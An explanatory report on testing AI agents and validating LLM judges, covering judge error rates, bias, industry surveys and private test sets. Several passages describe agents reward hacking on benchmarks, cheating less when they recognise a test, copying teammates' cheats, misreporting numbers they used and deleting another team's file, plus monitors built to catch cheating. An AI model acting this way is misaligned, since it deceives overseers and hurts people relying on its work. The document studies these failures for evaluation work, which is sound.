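In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using. A grader that checked only the free space would have passed the agent.

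The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which includes Fable 5.2's rate and almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Low failure rates in tests may not carry over to real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on a task with an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a single task, but it suggests that a model might cheat less in a recognisable test than in real use.

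Cheating can make a product or model look much more capable than it is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 traces. With the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. In the remaining passes, they cheated, for example by finding published solutions online or reading the file that contained the answer. The basic prompt didn't forbid this, and looking up a solution might be sensible in a real job, but the 41.5% pass rate still didn't measure hacking skill.

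Explicit rules reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

Agents that can see one another's work may also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, with no earlier work to see, 33% cheated. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did the same. This is another reason to clear out old files between trials and to keep some checks where the agent can't read them.

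### Reading traces before believing a score

At Anthropic, someone examines the test and reads some of the traces before anyone accepts a score. The traces show whether a failed trial was the agent's mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer, and whether the agent did the work in a successful trial.

Reading only the failures would miss cheating in the runs that passed. In the basic runs that Kouremetis audited, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, so reading five random passes would have given about a 90% chance of finding a case. Finding rarer cheating would take far more reading.

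The reader also has to check the agent's explanation against what it did. When peralice skimmed the runs in which a grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest, and the grader appeared to have a bug. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right. Fable 5.2 had reported slightly different numbers from the ones it had used, and the difference mattered.

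Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards is no substitute for testing it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cybersecurity tests in which five leading models all took forbidden shortcuts. When the testers asked the models about this behaviour, they called it wrong less than half the time.

Those tests came from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had too many traces for people to read. It used a language model as a monitor to look for cheating in them, and revised the monitor several times to reduce false accusations. It then tested the monitor on examples that people had found by hand to measure how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as minimums.

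## Checking an automated judge against human labels

Because people had already found some cases of cheating by hand, AISI could estimate how much its monitor missed. Any team that uses an LLM judge needs examples like these, labeled by people it trusts.

Teams use LLM judges for questions that code can't answer and that people don't have time to answer thousands of times. A word search can't tell whether the clinic's scribe recorded every denial from a consultation, because patients deny chest pain in dozens of ways. A language model can compare the transcript with the note in seconds, but its verdict may be wrong.

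Automated judges often approve work they should reject. For AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models assess feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught under 25% of the incorrect feedback. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes a similar result from the GPT-3.5 era, when a judge approved more than 95% of accurate summaries but caught only 30% to 60% of inaccurate ones. A team that relies on a judge like this will see good scores even if its product is poor.

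### One question and three sets of examples

*AI Evals* recommends a separate pass-or-fail judge for each failure mode. "Does the note keep every 'no' from the consultation?" works better than "Rate this note from 1 to 5" because the team can see what went wrong when a note fails. The judge should also get only the material it needs, since irrelevant text can make it less accurate. The team can find out what the judge needs by removing one piece at a time and checking whether its verdicts get worse.

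An expert then labels 100 to 200 outputs for that failure mode. Husain and Shankar prefer a single expert here too, but Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* describes using three or more and taking the majority verdict. It treats an agreement score of 0.61 to 0.80 between the experts as good. If the score is higher, it advises checking whether the task is too easy.

The team divides the labelled outputs into three sets:

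- **Training set (10–20%):** examples that can go into the judge's prompt.
- **Development set (40–45%):** examples for improving the prompt. The team runs the judge, reads the cases where it disagrees with the expert, rewords the prompt and tries again.
- **Test set (40–45%):** held-out examples that the team uses only once, when the judge is finished.

Ideally, the development and test sets should each include 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails. *Validate Evaluator* (2026), a set of instructions for coding agents on skills.sh, sets a target for the judge of passing more than 90% of the good outputs in the development set and failing more than 90% of the bad ones.

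All this takes work, and the judge needs regular maintenance. Husain and Shankar therefore advise building one only for failures that persist after the team has tried the obvious fixes.

### Why 88% agreement can mislead

In this invented example, the clinic tests its judge on 200 notes that a doctor has labelled. A note is bad if it is missing a "no".

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
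| Good notes | 141 | 9 | 150 |
| Bad notes | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The judge agrees with the doctor on 176 of 200 notes, or 88%, but a judge that passed every note would still score 75% while catching none of the bad ones.

Agreement also depends on what share of the notes are bad. If half were bad, the same judge would agree with the doctor only 82% of the time. The clinic should instead report the judge's accuracy on good and bad notes separately. The judge passes 94% of good notes, which meets the 90% target, but it fails only 70% of bad ones, which is well short of the target.

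Technical reports often call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but the meaning of "positive" varies. In *AI Evals* it means that an error is present, so the clinic's true positive rate is 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a correct output, which would make the rate 94%. Writing "passes 94% of good notes" is safer.

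Which rate matters more depends on the consequences of each mistake. A false alarm takes the doctor a minute to read, while a missed error may mislead the next clinician. For this reason, Voss (2026) generally advises putting catching failures first in *Ship Real Agents*, a workshop on testing agents.

### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

The clinic now runs the judge on 1,000 new notes, and it passes 88% of them. Some of the notes it passed are bad, and some it failed are good. The clinic can correct the 88% for both kinds of error if the judge makes them at the same rates as before.

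Let θ be the true share of good notes, q₁ the share of good notes that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad notes that it fails. The judge's pass rate, p, includes good notes that it rightly passes and bad notes that it wrongly passes:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = θ(q₁ + q₀ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the clinic, that is

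θ = (0.88 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.58 / 0.64 ≈ 90.6%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, which make the same two kinds of mistake.

So about 906 of the new notes are good and 94 are bad. The judge flags 70% of the bad ones, or about 66, and 6% of the good ones, or about 54. Only about 66 of the 120 flagged notes are bad, and the judge misses another 28 bad notes. The flags are still useful, because a doctor who reads the flagged notes will find a bad one more than half the time, compared with about one time in 11 if she picks notes at random. They would be much less useful for a rarer failure. If only 1% of the notes were bad, just seven of about 66 flagged notes would be bad.

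The raw pass rate was slightly too low here, but with a worse scribe it would be too high. If only half the notes were good, the judge would still pass 62%. The raw rate also understates improvements, rising only 6.4 points when the true pass rate rises 10.

### How much 50 bad notes can tell the clinic

The 70% comes from only 50 bad notes, so its 95% Wilson interval is wide, from about 56% to 81%. If the other figures are right, the judge missed about 53 bad notes in the new batch at the low end of that range and about 15 at the high end.

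The corrected pass rate depends less on the 70%, and would vary only from 88% to 92% over the same range. It depends more on the 94% because most notes are good. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines the uncertainty in both rates with the uncertainty from the new sample. For the clinic, the formula gives an interval of about 84% to 98%.

If the doctor had instead labelled a random 200 of the new notes, the margin would have been about four points either way, compared with seven for the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. By their formula, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both passing and failing outputs is more precise only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited outputs to judge.

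The clinic's judge is therefore a poor way to measure this version of the scribe. It is more useful for picking notes to check, and for testing later versions without labelling another 200 notes each time. But reusing it is safe only if its error rates stay the same.

### When the correction makes things worse

Suppose a new version of the scribe loses just as many negations, but in subtler ways, so the judge now catches only half of the bad notes. The raw pass rate rises from 88% to about 90%, although the notes are no better. If the clinic applies the correction with its old error rates, it will report 93.6%, making the false improvement look even bigger.

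*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real answers to biology questions from a benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but according to the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, Gemma's estimated deficit grew to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49 points that wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma.

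Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by q₁ + q₀ − 1, the denominator of the correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The clinic's judge scores 0.64, while Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 greatly magnifies any mistake.

Another method, which used separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points, which was too high. Biology was a severe case, and both models are small and old, so the example doesn't show how often comparisons go this wrong. But even in maths, where the judge did better and the two models were almost equally accurate, the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma clearly behind.

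Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a judge's results state:

- whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method
- how many human labels there were, and whether they covered each model separately
- the judge's error rates for each class, with intervals
- for a comparison, how much the judge's quality differs between the models
- which sources of chance the intervals take into account

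If these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim, not searching for a method that gives a better result.

### Length, order and family

Judges can treat two products differently for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the length of their answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking.

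A judge's preference for longer answers is not all bias, because longer answers may be more complete. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 200 news articles. When a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer summary 74% of the time, though the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The figure fell to 57% when every summary had to be about a tenth of its article's length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding directly and found that three judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A team can check its own judge by calculating its error rates separately for long and short outputs.

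Judges may also favour their own answers. This is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answer above a rival's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers first more often than any other model's. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol did so by almost three places and the smaller Qwen model by a third of a place.

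*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that older open models gave answers from their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support than other judges did. The judges didn't know which model had written which answer, so hiding the names is not enough to prevent this bias. Showing the names even reduced it slightly. A preference for familiar style is a likelier explanation, since much of the bias correlated with how predictable the text was to the judge.

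Not every study finds this bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, while nine did the opposite. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no preference for a judge's own model family after allowing for differences in quality. Husain and Shankar think using the same model for the product and the judge is usually fine if the judge answers a narrow yes-or-no question and agrees well with human labels. Ansari and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their judges ranked answers on overall quality. The risk is greater when a team uses one company's model to choose between that company's models and a rival's.

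The order of the answers matters only when a judge compares them. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and found that between 24% and 53% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. A judge choosing at random would flip 50% of the time. Allowing ties and judging each criterion separately reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

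Those judges date from 2024 and 2025. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that LLM judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Newer models may explain only part of the difference, because Zarei and colleagues' summaries were very similar to each other, which makes a judge more likely to change its verdict.

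Lukassen and colleagues also found order bias in all eight of the typed decision models they tested. These models give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and they cost about 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A team might still choose one for its lower cost, but it should check the model against human labels first.

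### How closely judges match people

Agreement between LLM judges and people varies a great deal by task. Zarei and colleagues cite 2025 work by Szymanski and others in which LLM judges agreed with experts about two-thirds of the time on tasks that needed specialist knowledge. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, a weighted panel of frontier models reached a kappa of 0.55 with human annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

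People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their labels. Two language researchers who labelled 400 pairs of answers for Awuni and colleagues gave the same verdict on 66.5% of them. On the pairs where they agreed, the panel of older models matched their verdict 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

There is less evidence for the newest models. Ansari and colleagues' judges include several released in 2026, but doctors had not finished checking the judges' rankings when the paper came out. The study therefore shows that the judges disagree systematically, but not which of them a doctor would agree with. A judge that does well on medical questions may still be poor at spotting a missing "no", so the clinic would need its own labels even if the published figures were excellent.

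### Can a team trust a judge it can't see inside?

People who distrust LLM judges often object that nobody can trace how a judge reached its verdict, so using one to check another model seems to add a second system that nobody understands.

A team can measure how often an automated judge is wrong without knowing how it works. Doctors rely on screening tests on the same basis, and human graders can't fully explain their verdicts either. The team can also save the judge's exact prompt and every verdict, so that anyone with access can rerun the test and look at the mistakes.

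A judge's written explanations can also help. In Voss's workshop, a judge failed all 13 of an agent's financial reports. Its explanations showed that it was objecting to figures from 2026, apparently because it treated 2026 as the future. A second judge, which could see the agent's research, found all 13 reports faithful to that research. This showed that the first judge had lacked the evidence it needed, though it didn't prove that the research was right. Explanations can also be wrong. Atla's reviewers accepted fewer than two-thirds of the explanations its judge wrote.

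*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a simple statistical model that uses a judge's internal activity just before its verdict. For all four judges in the study, the model helped to predict whether the verdict would change if the answers swapped places. These predictions are useful because the verdicts that flipped were right only about half the time. However, the method needs access to the judge's internals, which companies usually don't give their customers.

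The objection is stronger when conditions change. The judge's error rates apply only to notes like the ones the expert labelled, and a company may update the model behind the judge. The clinic should rerun the judge on its labelled notes after any such update, and have the expert label new notes when the scribe starts to write differently.

Error rates also can't explain why the judge reached a particular verdict. If the judge passes a note that is missing a "no" and a patient is harmed as a result, knowing that it catches 70% of such notes is little help. Where one missed error could do serious harm, a clinician still needs to check the note.

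## How widely this work is done and whether it leads to fixes

Few teams check their graders as carefully as the clinic in the last example, and many run no tests at all. Most organisations that build agents record what their agents do, which gives them plenty of raw evidence about failures, but only about half test the agents on a fixed set of cases. People who do test often can't work out what to change when a score is bad.

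### How many teams run tests

The largest survey to ask about testing is LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*. LangChain, which sells software for building and testing agents, collected 1,340 responses over two weeks in late 2025. Just over half of the organisations (52.4%) ran tests on fixed sets of cases. The table compares all respondents with those whose agents were already in production.

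| | All respondents | Agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some record of what agents do | 89% | 94% |
| Can inspect individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
| Evaluate live use | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| Do no evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Since 94% of the organisations with agents in production kept records and 22.8% did no evaluation, at least 16.8% must have kept records without evaluating them. The figure for all companies could well be higher, because nearly two-thirds of the respondents worked in technology, and people who answer a survey from a company that sells testing tools are probably more interested in testing than most.

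Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents with real users for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They also surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected outputs and relied instead on A/B tests, users' feedback and monitoring.

Some of these teams would have found it hard to build a test set. In regulated fields there was little public data, and teams could need months to collect and label their own. One agent helped clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. Its team learned about mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

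Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed systems relied on people to check outputs and 52% relied on LLM judges. Only 31 respondents answered that question. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure would run from about 57% to 86%.

Large companies have the same difficulties. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 responses, under 3%, and only 182 of those covered work with language models. The response rate was low partly because the mailing list included anyone who had contributed to a code repository that used a language model.

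Of the people who answered, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation, and 36.3% reported that teams lacked proper evaluation or did it inconsistently. Van der Maden and colleagues misquote both figures, saying that Microsoft's teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation.

About half of respondents (50.6%) had tried LLM judges, but only 29.6% had tried running their tests automatically on a schedule. Nearly everyone who had tried a practice called it at least somewhat useful. This was true even of LLM judges, although 65.6% of respondents complained that evaluations using language models were unreliable. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to which practices work, and Nahar and colleagues didn't test that separately.

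Privacy rules also stopped some of Microsoft's engineers from doing error analysis in the usual way, by reading customers' conversations. About a quarter of respondents had tried using a language model to read the conversations and report on their quality without revealing what people had written. A team that does this can learn that quality has dropped, but can't read the traces to find out why.

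Testing has become more central to development in the two years since the Microsoft study, at least among people who build coding agents and similar tools. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations between February and May 2026 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*. Teams increasingly decided how to evaluate an agent before they built it. One interviewee's company had its own tests for almost every feature, and a research team to help write them.

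Even so, 18 of the 20 said they had no reliable way to tell whether an agent's work was good. One had run the same model with the same software twice and got different scores, so he couldn't tell whether a failure was bad luck or a flaw in the design. Others said that a solution could fail old tests even when it was better than the one the tests were written for, or that running every test after every change cost too much.

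This result is striking because code is one of the easiest things to check automatically. Anyone can see whether a program runs, but there is no similar check for a consultation note. Code that passes its tests can still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, so a lack of money or expertise probably isn't the main explanation.

A survey of more than 1,000 engineers in *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, from the investment firm Amplify Partners, found that most respondents still adapt a model's behaviour by rewriting prompts. Among teams using agents, the share whose agents could change data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. Mistakes by those agents can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat window. The survey doesn't give a newer figure for how many teams test.

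### What teams do when they evaluate

A survey answer of "yes, we evaluate" could describe many different practices. Van der Maden and colleagues asked 19 practitioners for details, interviewing each for 45 to 60 minutes between February and May 2025. They included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and two people in marketing. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, and most built on models that someone else had trained.

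Two of the researchers labelled three transcripts separately, compared their labels and agreed on a list, which they then used for the rest. They identified ten practices.

| Practice | People (of 19) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting users' feedback | 17 | Thumbs up or down in the app |
| Working with experts | 15 | Lawyers check legal accuracy |
| Defining what to judge | 14 | "Useful" becomes "saves money or improves quality" |
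| Choosing measurements | 14 | One score that colleagues can understand |
| Running automated tests | 13 | Comparing an output's words with a model answer |
| Agreeing on aims with colleagues | 13 | A meeting about what "quality" means |
| Vibe checks | 12 | "Hammering" the system to expose errors |
| Turning one-off checks into reusable tests | 11 | A test for each product requirement |
| Arguing for time and money | 10 | Making the case for user studies |
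| Documenting methods | 6 | A shared library of prompts |

Simple ratings were the most common practice, but six interviewees questioned their value. One, who worked on a legal research tool, explained that an answer can be wrong in several specific ways and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Watching people use the product was more informative. For example, when a car's voice assistant did something only roughly related to a request, the engineers saw a bug, but the person in the car was delighted.

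Public benchmarks helped some teams choose a model, but nobody ran a full benchmark suite on a finished product. One interviewee, who built tools to automate business processes, called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Only three of the 19 used LLM judges.

Only six people described writing down their methods for others to use. This is the smallest number in the table, and it may matter most. If a designer can tell that a chatbot's tone is wrong but has never recorded how she can tell, her colleagues lose that knowledge when she leaves.

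*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that practitioners' informal testing isn't due to a lack of training. It analyses 99 reports by students on a university software course, where 21 teams each built an application around a language model. The students had learned several formal testing methods, and testing counted towards their grade. The most common approach was still to explore the application by hand with some goals in mind, and unplanned manual testing came second. Fewer teams wrote out test cases in advance, and fewer still automated tests of how the parts worked together.

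The course included a lecture on writing prompts but didn't teach students how to test them, so better teaching might still have helped. The students also knew that their reports would affect their grades, which gave them a reason to overstate how thoroughly they had tested.

### The score nobody knew how to use

Of the 19 people Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, which the researchers call the results-actionability gap. Thirteen had trouble defining a good output, and the same number had trouble choosing a method. Ten struggled to agree with colleagues on what they were evaluating, and ten faced practical obstacles such as unreliable services or the cost of experts.

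One interviewee, who worked for a large company that made case management software, held a meeting to settle what her colleagues meant by quality and found that they all meant different things. They eventually chose groundedness, which is whether the customer's documents support the answer. The product managers could understand it, and it was the option people rejected least.

She then asked what the team would do if the product got a groundedness score of 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer, and the best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends". When she asked whether they would withdraw the product if its scores were bad, nobody replied. She feared that the team might ignore any results it didn't like.

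This team had a measurement but had never decided which scores were acceptable or who would act on a bad one, so a better measurement wouldn't have helped. Another interviewee said that when testers find problems late in development, companies often launch anyway and promise to fix them later, but then nobody wants to pay for the repairs.

But even a team that wants to act may not know what to fix. Suppose a shop's chatbot gets a groundedness score of 0.5. Any of these faults could produce the same number:

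| Possible fault | How to check |
|---|---|
| The search returns the wrong documents | Paste in the right document by hand and see whether the answer improves |
| The prompt lets the model answer from general knowledge | Tell it to use only the documents |
| The model misreads good documents | Give another model the same prompt and documents |
| The judge rejects answers that the documents support | Have a person check some of its verdicts |

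Each check takes time, and a real product has more parts than this. One interviewee with a product like this said his team had to build a separate set of tests just to find the cause. Another, faced with all the settings he could adjust, asked, "Which dials do I change?"

Comments from users can be just as hard to act on. A team building a chatbot for training support showed it to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed the problem themselves. They believed her but didn't know whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

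Van der Maden and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. This usually makes the cause easier to find, but it can fail when two faults hide each other. In this hypothetical example, the shop improves both its search and its prompt, and measures how many customers get a correct answer about refunds:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old search | 50% | 52% |
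| New search | 53% | 85% |

If a system's search returns last year's refund policy instead of the current one, and its prompt lets the model ignore the documents, fixing only one leaves the other problem in place. A team that tested each fix separately would see a gain of two or three points and might discard both. Testing every combination would prevent this mistake, but six parts with two options each already give 64 combinations.

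Reading traces can lead to a fix more quickly. A note such as "The search returned last year's policy" shows the team where to look, but a score of 0.5 doesn't. Part of the gap between finding failures and fixing them therefore comes from scoring broad qualities such as groundedness before anyone has described the failures. Error analysis can't close the gap completely. "The chatbot was patronising" describes a failure clearly enough for someone to recognise it again, but leaves the cause as uncertain as a score would.

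The 17 interviewees all found this step difficult, but the count doesn't measure how often they failed at it. Not all of them had failed to improve their products. One asked how his team was supposed to use its results, but also said that keeping records of its evaluations had saved the team weeks of work.

The researchers also recommend planning for failures before building anything. For each part of the product, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice, and what it could change. A team that had done this for groundedness would have had a change to try when it saw the score of 0.5. A third suggestion is to keep a shared log of what people notice and meet for half an hour a week to update the criteria. These ideas come from teams that seemed to be coping well, and the study didn't test whether the ideas help other teams.

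### Whether good products need formal tests

Some practitioners doubt that formal tests are worth the effort. Their favourite example is Claude Code, which was reputedly developed by intuition and became very successful.

The people who build a coding agent can use it all day, and they are experts in the work it does. If it breaks something, they find out quickly and can fix it the same afternoon. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described using his company's agent this way while looking for ways to improve it. A test written for one model may check for a weakness that the next model doesn't have. Formal tests can also miss problems that people notice, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

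Judging prompts by intuition also takes much less time than formal review. In Lee and Kahng's interviews, one practitioner described sessions of an hour or two in which three developers tried queries and checked the logs. After about 100 queries, they settled on a prompt because the results looked good. At another company, staff could formally review outputs only about once a month, too rarely to check every change to a prompt.

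The 15 deployed agents without test sets show that a team can get a product to users without one. But Pan and colleagues chose systems that had reached users, so their study can't show how many teams without tests failed earlier. The teams behind the 15 agents ran A/B tests and consulted experts instead. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Close supervision can make up for a lack of tests, but it takes more of people's time as agents do longer jobs.

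Husain and Shankar defend systematic evaluation. When the Claude Code example came up in their 2025 podcast interview, they pointed out that others at Anthropic had already extensively tested the model it was built on. They also argued that watching how people use a product and following up on their complaints is a kind of evaluation. Most products don't have developers who are experts in the customer's work. An engineer can tell that his code is broken but may not know that a medical note has left out something important.

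Anthropic's own account partly supports each side. According to its January 2026 guide, Claude Code started with quick changes based on feedback from employees and users. The team later added tests, first for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, then for more complicated behaviour such as over-engineering.

Tests are most useful for catching changes that the team wouldn't notice straight away. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees reported that an agent's behaviour could change when a provider updated the model, even though the team had changed nothing. One interviewee said, "Without evaluation, you are completely blind." A developer who tries five familiar prompts may miss such a change, but regression tests would probably catch it.

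The two sides often mean different things by "evals". Plenty of successful products started without a suite of automated tests, but hardly any serious team does without evals if the word includes reading traces and running A/B tests. Husain and Shankar themselves start with traces instead of tests. They usually read 100, which is about the number of queries those three developers tried, so the dispute isn't mainly about how much work to do at the start.

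Practitioners still disagree about whether a team should record the failures it finds and check for them again after every change. The answer depends largely on who would notice a mistake. Waiting to start these checks may do little harm for a coding agent whose developers use it every day, but it would be reckless for a clinic's AI scribe, where neither the developer nor the doctor is likely to notice a missing "no".

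### Whether informal judgement is only a stopgap

Earlier researchers mostly treated the heavy use of manual checks as a problem that better metrics would solve. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that these checks may instead be a necessary adaptation to the way language models work. They give four reasons:

- Models are general, but each product has a specific job, so public scores say little about it.
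- Outputs vary, and reasonable people can disagree about which ones are correct.
- Familiar metrics produce numbers without showing what to do next.
- New evaluation tools often take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

The second reason is the strongest. If users disagree about whether a chatbot is patronising, someone has to decide whose opinion counts before a metric can settle the matter. Criteria drift supports the same conclusion. The first reason supports writing tests for the product, but those tests can be formal. The last reason could disappear as tools improve.

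Interviews can show that people rely on their judgement and value it, but not that they have no alternative. One participant called vibe checks "irreplaceable", while others were embarrassed by how unscientific their methods were. Eleven were trying to make their checks reusable. The researchers also recruited partly through professional networks, so they probably missed teams that had given up on evaluation.

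Lyu and colleagues interviewed people a year later, mostly at much richer companies, and nearly all of them still lacked a signal they trusted. This makes it less likely that inexperience alone explains the difficulty.

The argument for human judgement is therefore good, but it doesn't show that the judgement has to be informal. One of the 19 interviewees was developing a creative writing assistant and needed each character to sound like a real person. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, considered how the lines would sound aloud, and scored each result out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. She said the scores were still based on vibes, but she could use them to compare prompts.

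## Why most of the findings are never published

Even when practitioners keep careful records of what fails, people outside the company rarely see them. Companies have some good reasons for this, such as protecting customers' privacy. But most of those reasons only justify withholding conversations and test cases, and a company can often describe a failure mode without releasing either.

### Customers' secrets

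A trace from the clinic's AI scribe records a patient's private conversation with a doctor. The engineer can't post it online, and removing the name may not be enough if the patient has a rare illness that could identify them. Business customers have secrets too, such as how large a refund they will give without a manager's approval.

Parahelp makes agents that answer support requests for companies such as Perplexity. In 2025 it let the startup investor Y Combinator show one of its prompts on a podcast. According to InfoCaptor's *State-Of-The-Art Prompting For AI Agents*, an automatic transcript of the episode, the prompt ran to about six pages, but the part with each customer's own rules was missing. The hosts explained only that this part was specific to the customer, so it was probably left out for confidentiality.

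Confidentiality rules are easier to document at organisations that test unreleased models. METR sorts its information into six levels of secrecy (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### What a rival could learn from a test set

A competitor that got hold of a leasing assistant's prompt might find the instruction "confirm the new date before moving a tour". It could copy the rule but wouldn't know which problem it solved. With the test set, the competitor could see which requests had gone wrong and try them on its own product without first reading hundreds of traces.

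The podcast's hosts say that Parahelp was willing to share its prompt partly because it considers its evals the real "crown jewels". Without them, nobody can tell why the prompt is written as it is. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) similarly says that companies that log their product's work and have experts correct it will get a dataset that is "hard to copy". After a dinner with founders at OpenAI, an investor wrote in Founder Collective's *Open AI Founders Table Dinner, SF Edition* that private evals might be a startup's best defence against competitors, though he said he could be wrong.

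All of this comes from people with a stake in the matter. Investors want their startups to own something that rivals can't copy, and OpenAI sells evaluation tools. Their opinions help explain why companies keep tests private, but can't show how much a rival would gain from seeing the tests.

### Tests that end up in training data

Publishing a test can also ruin it. If the clinic put 50 consultations online with correct notes, a developer might collect them as training data. The next model could then reproduce those notes but still leave every "no" out of its notes on a new consultation. Even a charity with no competitors has this reason to keep its tests private.

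SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark that tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce human-written fixes from the benchmark. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work.

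OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because the tasks are public, other people can examine them and dispute the audit. A private test set could have just as many broken tests without outsiders knowing.

Keeping a test offline doesn't fully protect it either, because testing a commercial model normally requires sending the questions to its provider, which may log them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial of cryptographically secure environments meant to make private benchmarks more trustworthy.

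### Knowledge that never becomes a document

Some knowledge stays private because nobody writes it down. In van der Maden and colleagues' study, only six of the 19 practitioners described documenting their methods. The public learned that the expert testers were uneasy about GPT-4o only because OpenAI released the model anyway and then had to explain what went wrong.

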